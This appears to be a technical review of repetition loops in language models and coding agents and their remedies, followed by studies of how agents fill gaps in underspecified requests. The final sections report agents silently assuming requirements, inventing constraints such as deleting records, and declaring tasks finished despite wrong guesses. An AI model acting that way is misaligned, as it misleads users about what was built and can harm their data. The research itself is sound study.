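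In that model, changing certain layers prevented the loop, but these were not the layers that contributed most to the looping token. For two of the larger models, the researchers also ranked neurons by their apparent role in each of several loops from the same prompt, and the rankings had little in common between loops. A neuron's apparent importance in one loop may therefore be weak evidence of its role in another.

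Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, come closest to separating the start of a loop from its continuation. They gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and decoded greedily, and 82% of the outputs became repetitive. For each of these natural loops, they built a second prompt that contained the repeated passage twice, so the model would produce the same output by copying. They then compared what happened inside the model in the two cases.

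In the copied loops, the model's confidence started low and rose with each cycle. In the natural loops, it was high from the start, and many attention heads each contributed a little. Two heads that were active in the copied loops became fully active in the natural ones only at the second cycle, once there were two identical passages to copy. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that something else starts a natural loop and that copying then takes over. The models they tested are small and old, and the main results come from one with 1.4 billion parameters.

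### Loops in reasoning models

By 2023, better tuning data had made loops fairly rare in chat models, but loops became common again in reasoning models, which write long intermediate text before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures, with up to 30,000 tokens per answer.

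A response counted as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. The threshold is strict because a looser one, 10 tokens appearing 10 times, flagged 84% of the responses from one small model, and nearly all the extra cases were harmless, such as a long formula that the model needed repeatedly.

Several of the models were products of distillation, in which developers train a small model, the student, on text written by a larger one, the teacher. These are the results at temperature zero:

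| Model | Responses that looped |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B (teacher of both OpenThinker3 models) | 4% |

The last three rows are the most informative. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop as often as the teacher. OpenThinker3 1.5B looped more than seven times as often, so the excess must come from what it failed to learn. Pipis and colleagues call these failures errors in learning.

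Most models also looped more on harder problems. The researchers picked the 20 hardest and 20 easiest problems for each model, based on its accuracy at a temperature of 0.8. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. All the model families showed this pattern except Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models, which looped more on the easy problems. The Phi-4 models often found the answer and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

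Raising the temperature removed most loops. But even at high temperature, the student models wrote much longer responses than their teacher, which suggests that randomness got them out of loops without making them better at choosing the next step.

### Why a hard step favours repetition

Suppose a coding agent has a failing test. In the training examples, the programmer at this point makes the right fix 70% of the time and reruns the test 30% of the time. There are five equally common kinds of failure, and each needs a different fix, but the command to rerun the test is always the same. A model that can't tell the five kinds apart should learn to give each fix a probability of 14% and rerunning the test 30%, which makes rerunning the most likely single action.

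Proposition 3.1 of the paper gives the answer. Write $p$ for the probability of the easy step in the training data, so that the correct hard step has probability $1-p$, and let there be $n$ kinds of situation. A model that can't distinguish them has to use the same probabilities in all of them: $q_0$ for the easy step and $q_1,\ldots,q_n$ for the hard ones. Training minimises the average of the negative log-probability of what actually came next:

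$$\mathcal{L}=-p\log q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum under that constraint, shifting a little probability from one step to another can't lower the loss, so the rate of improvement has to be the same for every step. Call this common rate $\mu$:

$$\frac{p}{q_0}=\mu,\qquad \frac{1-p}{n\,q_i}=\mu$$

Hence $q_0=p/\mu$ and $q_i=(1-p)/(n\mu)$. Adding up all the probabilities gives $1/\mu$, and since the total is 1, $\mu=1$. The solution is

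$$q_0=p,\qquad q_i=\frac{1-p}{n}$$

The easy step, rerunning the test, keeps its full probability, while the probability of the harder step, fixing the code, is divided among the possible fixes. If the model assigns probability $p=0.3$ to rerunning the test and splits the rest equally among $n=5$ fixes, each fix gets only 0.14. Greedy decoding picks the most probable step, so it reruns the test, even though the programmer in the training data made a fix more than twice as often as they reran the test. If nothing important has changed afterwards, rerunning the test is still the most probable step, and the model does it again.

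Greedy decoding chooses the easy step whenever $n>(1-p)/p$. At $p=0.3$, three indistinguishable alternatives are enough.

Raising the temperature helps because the model in this example still gives a total probability of 0.7 to attempting some fix. At temperature 1, it reruns the test 30% of the time, compared with about 90% at temperature 0.2, according to the temperature formula. The added randomness breaks the loop, but the model is still guessing among five fixes, and even at temperature 1 only one attempted fix in five is the right one.

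The proposition is an extreme case, since real models can usually tell situations apart to some degree. It also applies only when the easy step leads back to where the model was. Reasoning text contains many such steps, because it often restates a fact or returns to an earlier idea. This may be why the ordinary chat versions of Phi-4 and some Qwen models looped much less than the reasoning versions.

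### Testing the idea on graphs

Pipis and colleagues built a puzzle in which they knew the correct probability of each step, because nobody knows this for a real model. A path leads from a start point to a hub, where it splits into five branches, one of which reaches the goal. The model receives a scrambled list of the connections and has to write out a walk to the goal. In the training walks, each move went towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3.

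The hub is the only difficult point, because there the model must work out from the list which branch ends at the goal. Everywhere else there is a single way forward, and going back to the start is always easy. The researchers trained a model with 85 million parameters on two million of these walks, and it behaved much as the proposition predicts. With greedy decoding, it moved back and forth between the start and the hub and reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random.

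With shorter branches, the same model learned to choose correctly at the hub, and the loops disappeared. They came back when the researchers shrank the model. On a short-branch puzzle, a one-layer version went from the hub back to the start an average of 53 times per walk, a two-layer version 10 times, and the full twelve-layer version never. The small versions also gave the return to the start a probability above the correct 0.3, which the proposition doesn't predict.

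In a variant where the training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, sampling at a temperature of 1 mostly ended the loops. The model's walks were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's, much like the overlong responses of the small reasoning models.

The original graph experiments had an error in their padding, the filler that makes training examples equal in length. Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected models, which changed some figures but not the main conclusions.

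### Errors that recur

A model can also loop when no step is hard. In another version of the puzzle, each training walk took one of the five branches at random and went back to try again if that branch didn't lead to the goal. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, such as 0.25 for one branch and 0.15 for another.

These small errors did harm because they usually repeated from one visit to the next. The model rated the same branch highest on consecutive visits to the hub in 80% of cases. Under greedy decoding, even a slight preference fixed the choice, so the model visited its favoured branch an average of 11.8 times per walk and reached the goal only 44% of the time. At every positive temperature tested, it reached the goal about 99% of the time, and at temperature 1 its walks were as short as they should be.

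The model's preference for the same branch must be at least partly learned in training, not just copied from its own earlier choices. The second-ranked branch was also the same on consecutive visits in 60% of cases, and greedy decoding never selects that branch, so the model had no earlier choice of it to copy. When the researchers changed the training walks to slightly favour untried branches, the model stopped revisiting branches and solved every puzzle.

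Pipis and colleagues found similar behaviour in OpenThinker3 1.5B. On a problem about numbers divisible by 22, the model made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started over several times in a row. A coding agent that abandons a failed fix, rereads the file and writes the same fix would be doing much the same thing.

### What starts a loop and what sustains it

Hard steps and recurring errors can start a loop even in a model that has no tendency to copy itself. In the basic puzzle with exploratory walks, the probability of going back to the start stayed near 0.3 no matter how many times the model had already gone back. The loop continued only because greedy decoding kept making the same choice.

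The researchers then replaced 0.1% of the training walks with ones that went back and forth endlessly between start and hub. These were too few to change how the model behaved at first, but after several returns to the start, the probability of another return rose towards 1. A few training examples thus caused self-reinforcement, as Li and colleagues would expect. In a version without exploration, at a temperature of 0.2, self-reinforcement raised the average number of returns from about 6 to 34.

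Real loops show the same build-up. In two of OpenThinker3 1.5B's responses, the probability of the top token looked normal when the final loop began and then climbed towards 1. The researchers also had a better model, the teacher QwQ-32B, continue one of these responses greedily. When they cut the response off at the first contradiction, QwQ-32B found the mistake in all five attempts. When they cut it off later, after the small model had got stuck repeating sums, QwQ-32B repeated them too in all five attempts. The later step may have been harder, but the existing repetition probably contributed.

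So self-reinforcement and copying heads best explain why loops last, while errors in learning better explain why many begin. But self-reinforcement can also help start a loop. Xu and colleagues found that one earlier copy is enough to raise the probability of another, so a single harmless repeat can lead to a loop when the model's next step was already uncertain. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), which deals with loops in models that transcribe scanned documents, likewise concludes that the problem has no single root cause.

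Missing knowledge may also cause loops. When Lazaridis and colleagues let the larger Gemma 4 models write for longer, some spent thousands of tokens revisiting and rephrasing a fact that they couldn't recall. Recalling the fact resembles the hard step in the proposition, and restating the question resembles the easy alternative, but the experiments do not establish the cause.

### How far this carries over to code

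The self-reinforcement explanation carries over best to code. Dong and colleagues observed self-reinforcement directly when CodeLlama generated runs of `elif` branches. Copying heads also have plenty to copy in code, since even good programs contain runs of similar lines.

No one has tested the hard-step explanation on code the way Pipis and colleagues tested it on mathematics. They repeated their main comparisons on graduate-level science questions, where small models again looped more than large ones and student models looped more than their teacher. The link between difficulty and looping fits the high failure rate of repetitive agent runs in *SWE-smith*, but nobody has measured the probability those agents assigned to the right next step.

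Some repetition in code clearly has a source other than hard problems. Many of the loops that Liu and colleagues counted probably began after the model had finished a function. The model had trouble stopping, like the Phi-4 models that found the answer and couldn't finish. If hard problems caused these loops, we would expect more of them before the model solved the task than after.

Agents differ from the graph puzzle in that their actions bring in new information. Rerunning a test after an edit can produce a different error, which changes the choice the model faces. If the error message is identical, the agent is in nearly the same position as before, except that its context contains one more copy of the same command and output.

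Removing the history doesn't prevent loops either, because an agent without a record of what it has tried has no basis for choosing differently the next time. The Claude Code bug that cleared the model's earlier reasoning had roughly this effect.

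## Ways to stop repetition and what they cost

Developers can counter repetition by changing how the model chooses each token, processing its finished output, adjusting its parameters, or changing the harness. Most of these methods reduce repetition, but many also damage correct output. Code is especially vulnerable because even good programs contain a lot of repetition.

### Temperature and the repetition penalty

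Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, and the developers of open reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B recommend it. It removes most loops, but Pipis and colleagues call it a stopgap because the model still predicts the next step poorly and writes longer answers than necessary. It can also make code less likely to be correct. Dong and colleagues found that CodeLlama 7B solved 30.1% of HumanEval problems with greedy decoding and 22.6% at a temperature of 0.8.

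The repetition penalty instead lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. *CTRL* (2019), which describes a language model of that name, introduced the penalty so that a model could decode almost greedily without looping. It divides the score $z_i$ of a used token by a constant $\theta$:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/(\tau\theta_i)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/(\tau\theta_j)}},\qquad \theta_i=\begin{cases}\theta & \text{if token } i \text{ has already appeared}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

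*CTRL* recommends a repetition penalty $\theta$ of about 1.2. The original rule divides a used token's score by $\theta$, which makes the token more likely if its score is negative. For example, −6 divided by 1.2 is −5. The standard version today divides positive scores by $\theta$ and multiplies negative ones by it.

Suppose a program already contains a variable called `total_price`. The model now has to choose between that name, with a score of 20, and a new name, `total_cost`, with a score of 17. If each name is a single token and the temperature is 1, the penalty has this effect:

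| Penalty | Score of `total_price` | Probability of `total_price` |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (none) | 20.0 | 95% |
| 1.15 | 17.4 | 60% |
| 1.20 | 16.7 | 42% |
| 1.30 | 15.4 | 17% |

With a repetition penalty of 1.2, greedy decoding picks a variable that does not exist, although the model gave the right one a probability close to 1. The penalty treats necessary and pointless repeats alike, but correct code has to reuse names, keywords, brackets and equals signs. In Dong and colleagues' test, the penalty cut CodeLlama's HumanEval score from 30.1% to 9.2%.

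The effect of a repetition penalty varies between models. Liu and colleagues applied a penalty of 1.2 to six DeepSeekCoder models on two Python benchmarks. The share of problems solved by the tuned 1.3B model fell from 18.5% to 0.2%, but the other five models improved, with the tuned 33B model rising from 15.3% to 31.3%. Greedy decoding had produced so much repetition in these models that the penalty probably fixed more programs than it broke.

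Lazaridis and colleagues asked two Gemma 4 models for a long program in Rust, a programming language, and generated it 30 times at each repetition penalty. At 1.00 and 1.15, the smaller model, E4B, wrote sound code every time. At 1.30, 22 of its 30 programs ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens, and at least 20 of those had degraded into invalid Rust. In one, the model had replaced `writeln!` with `writable!`, a command that does not exist. The 31-billion-parameter model finished all its programs cleanly at every setting. The test used a single prompt, so a penalty of 1.15 may still cause harm on other prompts.

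The penalty also doesn't reliably stop repetition. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, point out that it lowers a token's score by the same factor whether the token has appeared once or hundreds of times. A common alternative, the frequency penalty, grows each time a token appears. In long outputs it eventually blocks tokens the model needs, and the model may repeat one token until the penalty becomes too large, then start repeating another.

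Ginart and colleagues' own method borrows an idea from file compression. It finds stretches of recent output that match something in the previous 512 tokens and penalizes the token that would extend the match, with a stronger penalty for longer and more recent matches. On mathematics and science questions, it removed practically all loops from two reasoning models, even with greedy decoding, and did not lower their accuracy. The ordinary repetition penalty left loops in up to about 4% of answers at low temperatures. The researchers designed and tested their method for natural language, and code contains much more legitimate repetition, so the result may not carry over to code.

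### Penalising repeated grammar

Dong and colleagues designed a method for code, called RPG (Repetition Penalization based on Grammar). It penalises repeated structure instead of repeated words:

1. As the model writes, a parser works out the grammatical role of each token, such as `elif`, condition, colon or body, and merges neighbouring tokens with the same role. Two branches with different numbers in them now look identical.
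2. The method searches this sequence for a stretch that an identical stretch follows directly. It sorts all the sequence's endings alphabetically, which places similar ones side by side and makes the search fast.
3. It counts the repeats, $c$, and multiplies the score $s$ of the tokens responsible for the repetition by $0.9^c$.
4. The model takes the token with the highest adjusted score.

Suppose `elif` has a score of 20, the token that would end the chain has 17, and each repeat cuts the score of `elif` by 10%. After one repeat, `elif` has 18 and the chain continues. After two, it has 16.2 and the chain ends. If self-reinforcement had raised its score to 30, the chain would end after six repeats. This allows a short, useful chain but makes an endless one steadily less likely.

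The researchers tested CodeLlama 7B on 1,024 pieces of code from real projects that were known to trigger repetition, and separately on HumanEval:

| Method | Stopped before the limit | Code compiled | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 29.7% | 30.1% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 76.9% | 36.5% | 22.6% |
| Repetition penalty | 82.8% | 39.5% | 9.2% |
| RPG | 88.9% | 63.8% | 32.5% |

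RPG was the only one of these remedies that also beat greedy decoding on HumanEval, though only slightly. It needs a grammar for each programming language, and the researchers built a second version for Go. It doesn't account for how many repeats the task requires. A program that handles 30 types of message may need 30 similar branches, but by the tenth repeat RPG has cut the score of the next one to about a third.

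### Repairing finished output

RPG has to change the model's token scores, which users of commercial assistants usually cannot do. Liu and colleagues' repair tool, DeRep, needs only the finished text. It looks first for repeats within a line, then for similar neighbouring lines, and finally for similar neighbouring blocks of two or more lines. It treats lines or blocks as similar if their word-similarity score is at least about 0.65 out of 1. DeRep keeps the first copy and deletes the rest, including an unfinished copy at the end.

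Liu and colleagues report that DeRep raised the average share of problems solved by the six DeepSeekCoder models from 10.8% with greedy decoding to 33.3%, a relative gain of 208.3%. The best alternative, contrastive search, is a decoding method that favours tokens unlike the preceding text, and it solved 18.4%. Much of DeRep's gain probably came from cutting off useless text after a correct answer. Combining DeRep with the repetition penalty gave only 16.6%, which makes sense because deleting repeats cannot restore a name that the penalty has changed.

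DeRep takes around 50 milliseconds to check a piece of code, but the model has already spent time and money producing the repeats. The rules could also delete lines that a program needs. Liu and colleagues' list of repetition patterns includes this one:

```java
int i = 0;
int j = 0;
int k = 0;
```

If later code uses all three variables, keeping only the first line breaks the program. The benefits were also much smaller in everyday use at a company, where most of the measured repetition remained.

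### Editing individual neurons

Lazaridis and colleagues tried to remove loops by changing a few of a model's internal components. They distinguished two kinds of loop in the Gemma 4 models. In a tight loop, the model repeats a short run of tokens exactly until it reaches the limit. In a soft loop, it continues a numbered list but gives the same answer for entry after entry.

To find neurons worth editing, the researchers recorded an output that looped, then switched off parts of each layer in turn and measured how the probability of the looping token changed. In the most promising layers, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to that probability. Finally, they removed, strengthened or reversed the output of the highest-ranked neurons and had the model write complete answers to see which edits stopped the loops.

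This last test was essential because in E2B, the smallest model, the most effective neuron barely affected the looping token at any single position. Its small influence seems to have built up over hundreds of tokens. Reversing this neuron cut loops from 13 to 0 in the 128 answers used to choose the edit. In 96 new answers, loops fell only from 6 to 4, because the edit fixed five and caused three others.

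Edits to more components worked better on new answers:

| Model | Components edited | Loops before, of 96 | Loops after, of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 |
| 26B | 3 experts (larger groups of neurons) | 9 | 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 |

All these loops occurred on reworded versions of the original prompts, so the test provides little evidence about other tasks. For the 26B model, editing three randomly chosen experts worked about as well. But the edits to the E4B model avoided the penalty's side effect, as all 30 of its Rust programs remained sound.

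Removing a loop does not ensure that the model finishes its answer. On the hardest lists, with limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the unedited 31B model finished 16 of 48 answers and the edited one finished 10. Editing reduced the 26B model's count from 14 to 9. Both edited models replaced many of their loops with endless attempts to correct facts they could not recall.

### Training against repetition

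Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, argued that the ordinary training objective was itself a main cause of repetition. They added a term that punishes the model for giving high probability to unwanted tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(x)-\alpha\sum_{c\in C}\log\bigl(1-p(c)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the correct next token, $C$ is the set of all earlier tokens except $x$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes repeats. With $\alpha=1$, an unwanted repeat with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.1. Because $C$ leaves out the correct token, this objective does not penalize necessary reuse, whereas the repetition penalty does.

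But lowering one token's probability raises the probability of others. When an unwanted token has a probability above 0.5, the update raises every other token's probability, whether or not that token fits. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) gives this rise in irrelevant tokens as a reason the method works poorly. Welleck and colleagues also proposed a second version, in which the model writes a continuation and training penalizes the tokens in its repeated phrases. This version reduced repetition substantially in fewer than 1,500 updates.

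Methods that work on prose may fail on code. When Dong and colleagues applied repetition dropout, which hides repeated phrases during training, to CodeLlama, the model solved only 13.9% of HumanEval problems. On the prompts that triggered repetition, it never stopped before reaching the output limit.

Final token preference optimization, a recent method from Liquid AI, trains a model to prefer a different token at the point where a loop starts. Lazaridis and colleagues tested it on Qwen3.5-4B with 400 new prompts. It reduced the number of looping answers from 181 to 0, while a neuron edit reduced it to 104. However, only 68 of the 181 answers then finished naturally, and the other 113 still ran to the length limit. Longer training left 26 looping answers and cut the model's score on a school mathematics test from 88% to 15%. The method brought no net improvement on the E4B model, where the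 procedure yielded far fewer training examples.

### Loop detectors in harnesses

Many harnesses monitor an agent's actions for loops, but sometimes the harness causes the loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) identifies 68 failures in agent software, all involving a repeated step without a firm limit. In one, the program kept prompting the model for a plan until it received one in a readable format. A cap on retries, time or cost prevents this, but a cap on the whole run can also end useful work, so developers add detectors specifically for repetition.

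A detector that compares only tool calls takes little compute. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that checks each tool name and its arguments against the last 20 calls and catches a loop within three repetitions. Its developers added it because their existing safeguards, such as a limit on steps and a counter of consecutive file reads, were too coarse to catch identical calls early. However, the detector could also flag an agent that is working normally, such as one that edits a file three times and runs the same test after each edit.

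The detector in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) counts only identical calls in a row. After five, it sends the agent a reminder. If the calls keep failing in the same way, it ends the run after eight. An edit between two tests resets the count, so the detector doesn't interrupt the agent in the previous example, but it also lets an agent alternate between two useless commands indefinitely.

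Comparing results as well as calls avoids some of these mistakes. *DeLoop* (2026), which uses repeated actions as a training signal, counts a call as a repeat if the agent has made it before and it returns the same result. In its example, an agent searches for unvisited servers three times without marking the one it has found, so it gets the same coordinates each time. Rerunning a test that now gives a different error does not count as a repeat. But if an agent waiting for a slow server correctly checks it six times and reads "still starting" each time, five of those checks count as repeats. A changing timestamp in the output could also make a real loop look like progress.

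Some harnesses use a second model to judge doubtful cases. In *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a simple rule first flags a possible loop. A model then reads a summary that includes the last 24 actions, and is instructed to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress, such as a changing error. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar check in tests of models. If an agent submits three or more answers without doing other work between them, GPT-4o-mini compares the answers, and the harness ends the run if they all mean the same thing. A second model can allow reasonable retries, but it adds cost and can make mistakes.

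Once the harness has found a loop, it also needs a suitable response. *RADAgent* (2026), an agent for processing DNA-sequencing data, used an open model that tended to repeat a tool call instead of stopping when it had finished. A message telling it to summarise its work stopped the loop in 12 of 14 cases. An agent stuck on a difficult bug needs a new approach as well as an interruption, which may be why the simple measures in *SWE-smith* reduced repetition but didn't help the agent solve more tasks. For such an agent, a loop detector mainly saves time and money.

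## How assistants fill gaps in instructions without asking

A wrong guess about what the user wanted is harder to spot than a loop, in which the same text or command visibly repeats. The code runs, the tests pass and the agent reports that it has finished, so the mistake may surface only when someone uses the feature.

### From an incomplete request to finished code

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "email customers a reminder before their subscription ends". This leaves at least two things unspecified: how many days ahead to send the reminder, and whether to send it to customers who have cancelled but have paid until the end of the month.

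The agent first has to notice these gaps. If it doesn't, it will write the model's most probable version, perhaps one that sends every customer a reminder seven days ahead.

An agent that notices a gap in its instructions can look for answers in the project. If the request doesn't say when to send a reminder, and the company already reminds free-trial users three days before their trial ends, three days is a sensible choice. But existing code can mislead, because the user may want to change what it does. The instructions for agents in *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test built around freelance software jobs, describe existing code as evidence of what the client wants, not proof.

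If the project contains no hint about cancelled customers, the agent can ask the programmer, leave those customers out and say so in its final message, or leave them out without mentioning it.

Assistants can fill many gaps without asking. In an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people decide what to build and leave the implementation to the agent. Few programmers would want to be asked what to name the reminder function. But whether cancelled customers receive an email is part of what to build, and a wrong guess would annoy customers.

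### Ambig-SWE: the same issues with and without the details

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) separately tested whether agents notice missing information, ask useful questions and use the answers. They counted an issue as underspecified if it lacked information that even an expert would need to solve it.

The study used the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which are bug reports and change requests that human reviewers had judged complete enough to solve. GPT-4o wrote a short version of each that described the general problem without the important details. On average, only about 18% of the words in the full issue also appeared in the short one. One issue was reduced to the statement that a tool for inheriting documentation failed on properties because it checked only for functions.

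Six models worked on the issues in OpenHands, an open-source harness, under three settings:

| Setting | What the agent received | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The full issue and the developers' discussion of it | Not possible |
| Hidden | The short issue | Not possible |
| Interaction | The short issue | Required by the prompt |

In the Interaction setting, GPT-4o simulated the user. It had the full issue, the developers' discussion and a list of the files that needed changing. It answered only from this material and otherwise replied that it didn't have the information. The agent's prompt said that the user was holding back helpful details and allowed the agent to contact the user up to three times.

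The researchers had to require questions because the models almost never asked any without explicit prompting, even when most of the issue was missing. Claude Sonnet 4 instead explored the code at length and tried several solutions. This made its runs in the Hidden setting so expensive that the researchers tested it on only 100 of the 500 issues.

Every model solved more issues when it received answers than when it didn't, but fewer than when it had the full issue. With answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on full issues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

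The paper's best-known figure, an improvement of "up to 74%", is the largest gain by any model relative to its own score in the Hidden setting. An agent that solved 20 of 100 short issues without asking would solve about 35 after a gain of that size. The figure compares an agent that couldn't ask with one that had to, so it shows how much the answers helped. An agent that could choose whether to ask would gain much less if it rarely did.

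The answers didn't reduce the number of steps either. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps with them and 65 without, and Qwen 3 Coder took about 65 in both settings.

Scores for the two newest models tested, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder, are uncertain because the paper's text and one of its tables don't match. In the Interaction setting, the text gives Claude Sonnet 4 a success rate of 41.8%, but the table implies about 62%. For Qwen 3 Coder, the text gives 46% and the table implies about 55%.

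### Noticing that something is missing

In a second experiment, each agent randomly received either the full or the short version of an issue and could choose whether to ask questions. Ideally, it would ask about every short issue and no full one.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tried three prompts. In the mildest, they told the agent to ask if anything was unclear and otherwise to go ahead. In the moderate one, they told it to check carefully for missing details. In the strongest, they told it that success depended on having all the relevant details, and to skip questions only if it was completely certain.

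In the table, "missed" is the share of short issues on which the agent didn't ask, and "needless" is the share of full issues on which it did:

| Model | Mild: missed | Mild: needless | Strong: missed | Strong: needless | Strong: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% | 63% |
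| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

With equal numbers of short and full issues, the share of correct decisions is

$$\text{correct}=1-\frac{\text{missed}+\text{needless}}{2}$$

Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of the three prompts. That was the right choice for every full issue and the wrong one for every short issue, so its accuracy was 50%. Llama 3.1 scored almost the same because it asked about nearly every issue. Missing information had little effect on whether either model asked.

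No single prompt wording worked for all the models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best with the moderate prompt, at 84% correct. DeepSeek-V2 asked less as the encouragement grew stronger. Even Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the six, missed 44% of the short issues when the prompt only told it to ask about anything unclear.

Qwen 3 Coder could ask questions when it had no alternative. For the Interaction setting, the researchers gave it a separate opening phase in which it could output only questions and had to wait for the answers. Without that phase, it often went straight to its usual bug-fixing routine without asking.

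The test counted only questions asked in the first three turns, because models that didn't ask early rarely asked later. An agent that spent longer reading the code and then asked a good question would count as having missed the gap, so the table may understate how often careful agents ask.

### What the agents asked

When the prompt required questions, the number and topics of the questions varied by model. Qwen 3 Coder generated the most, averaging 6.02 per issue, compared with 4.03 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.61 for Llama 3.1.

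To estimate how much the agents learned, the researchers used a separate model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If $Q$ is the embedding of the short issue and $P$ is the embedding of what the agent knew after the answers, the distance between them is

$$d=1-\frac{P\cdot Q}{\lVert P\rVert\,\lVert Q\rVert}$$

The answers to Qwen 3 Coder's questions moved the text by a distance of 0.179, compared with 0.171 for Claude Sonnet 4, so Qwen's extra questions added little. Llama 3.1 had the smallest distance, 0.101. A large distance shows that the answers contained new information, but not that the information helped. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 had almost the same distance, yet Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%.

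Llama 3.1 tended to ask general questions, such as whether a workaround existed, and the simulated user often had no answer. DeepSeek-V2 asked about implementation details, which a person reporting a bug may not know and which the agent could have found in the code. Haiku used the same three-question template for every issue.

The two Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first, then asked for details they couldn't find there, such as which method failed or what input caused the failure. A programmer new to the project would probably do much the same.

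Agents also need to use the answers. In some runs, the agent asked which files to change and the simulated user told it. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the issues where it had this information and 37.9% of the others. Qwen 3 Coder solved 52.4% with the information and 55.4% without it. Records of its runs show that the information was of little use because the agent searched the code anyway and found the same file locations again.

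The small drop in Qwen's score could easily be chance, since the agent received file locations for only about 93 issues. These comparisons also don't separate the effect of the information from the effect of the kind of issue that led an agent to ask for it. The records of repeated searching are better evidence that the agent followed a fixed routine regardless of the answer.

### Three failures on one vague request

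In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) used smaller tasks to study how models respond to unclear wording. They took 750 programming problems and had GPT-4o write three unclear versions of each. One left out the goal, another left out necessary conditions, and the third replaced a precise term with a vague one, such as "organize" for "sort".

They then examined failures on the vague terms and described three kinds: making a silent assumption, asking a generic question, and inventing a constraint. All three occurred even though the model was instructed to ask about anything ambiguous rather than guess.

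Suppose a user asks an assistant to "clean up the data" in a table of customers. Some customers have no phone number, which is optional, and some appear twice. The three failures might look like this:

| Failure | What the assistant does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Silent assumption | Runs `customers.dropna()`, which removes every row with a missing value | Customers without a phone number disappear and the duplicates stay |
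| Generic question | Asks, "Can you provide more details?" | The user doesn't know which details the assistant needs |
| Invented constraint | Decides that each email address belongs to one person and deletes the other rows | Couples who share an address lose one of their two records |

A useful question would be about a specific decision: "Some customers appear twice and some have no phone number. Should I merge the duplicates and keep the customers without a number?" The user can answer that in a few words.

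Li, Wu and Chang report that silent assumption was the most common of the three when the model had only one reply, but they don't give counts. GPT-4o solved 89.0% of the tasks after clarification and 8.9% of the unclear versions. Much of that drop was unavoidable. For example, one task was to write a function that sums the even numbers in a list of integers. In the unclear version, the function had to "process" the list, and no programmer could guess that this meant summing the even numbers.

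### When the guess is right

A model that doesn't ask for clarification may still write the right code, as probably happened in one of the failures that *ClarEval* describes. Told to "organize" a list of items based on their `id`, CodeLlama-70B sorted them in ascending order without asking. The original task was to sort the list by `id`, and Python sorts in ascending order by default.

Some correct guesses rest on general knowledge. In *Ambig-SWE*'s Hidden setting, Qwen 3 Coder worked on an issue about two-digit years in web dates. The existing code used a fixed cutoff of 70 to decide the century. The agent used its knowledge of internet standards, assumed that the cutoff was the problem and wrote a working fix. An expert might have done the same, but the issue and its solution were public, so they may have been in the model's training data.

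In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed one to three details from each of 419 programming problems and checked that the remaining text didn't reliably determine the missing details. At each turn, the model had to either ask one question or write the code. The tasks needed an average of 1.65 questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of only 0.29 and GPT-5 asked 0.70.

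Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 38.2% of the unclear problems, compared with 48.8% of the complete ones. Since it asked so few questions, many of its successes must have come from plausible guesses or from memory of the original problems, which were public. So the share of questions a model fails to ask is a poor estimate of the share of programs it gets wrong.

Other guesses failed. One problem asked for a palindrome that begins with the given text. The complete version included an example in which `ABC` becomes `ABCBA`. Without the example, the model appended the whole text in reverse and produced `ABCCBA`, which is also a palindrome, but the task required the shortest one.

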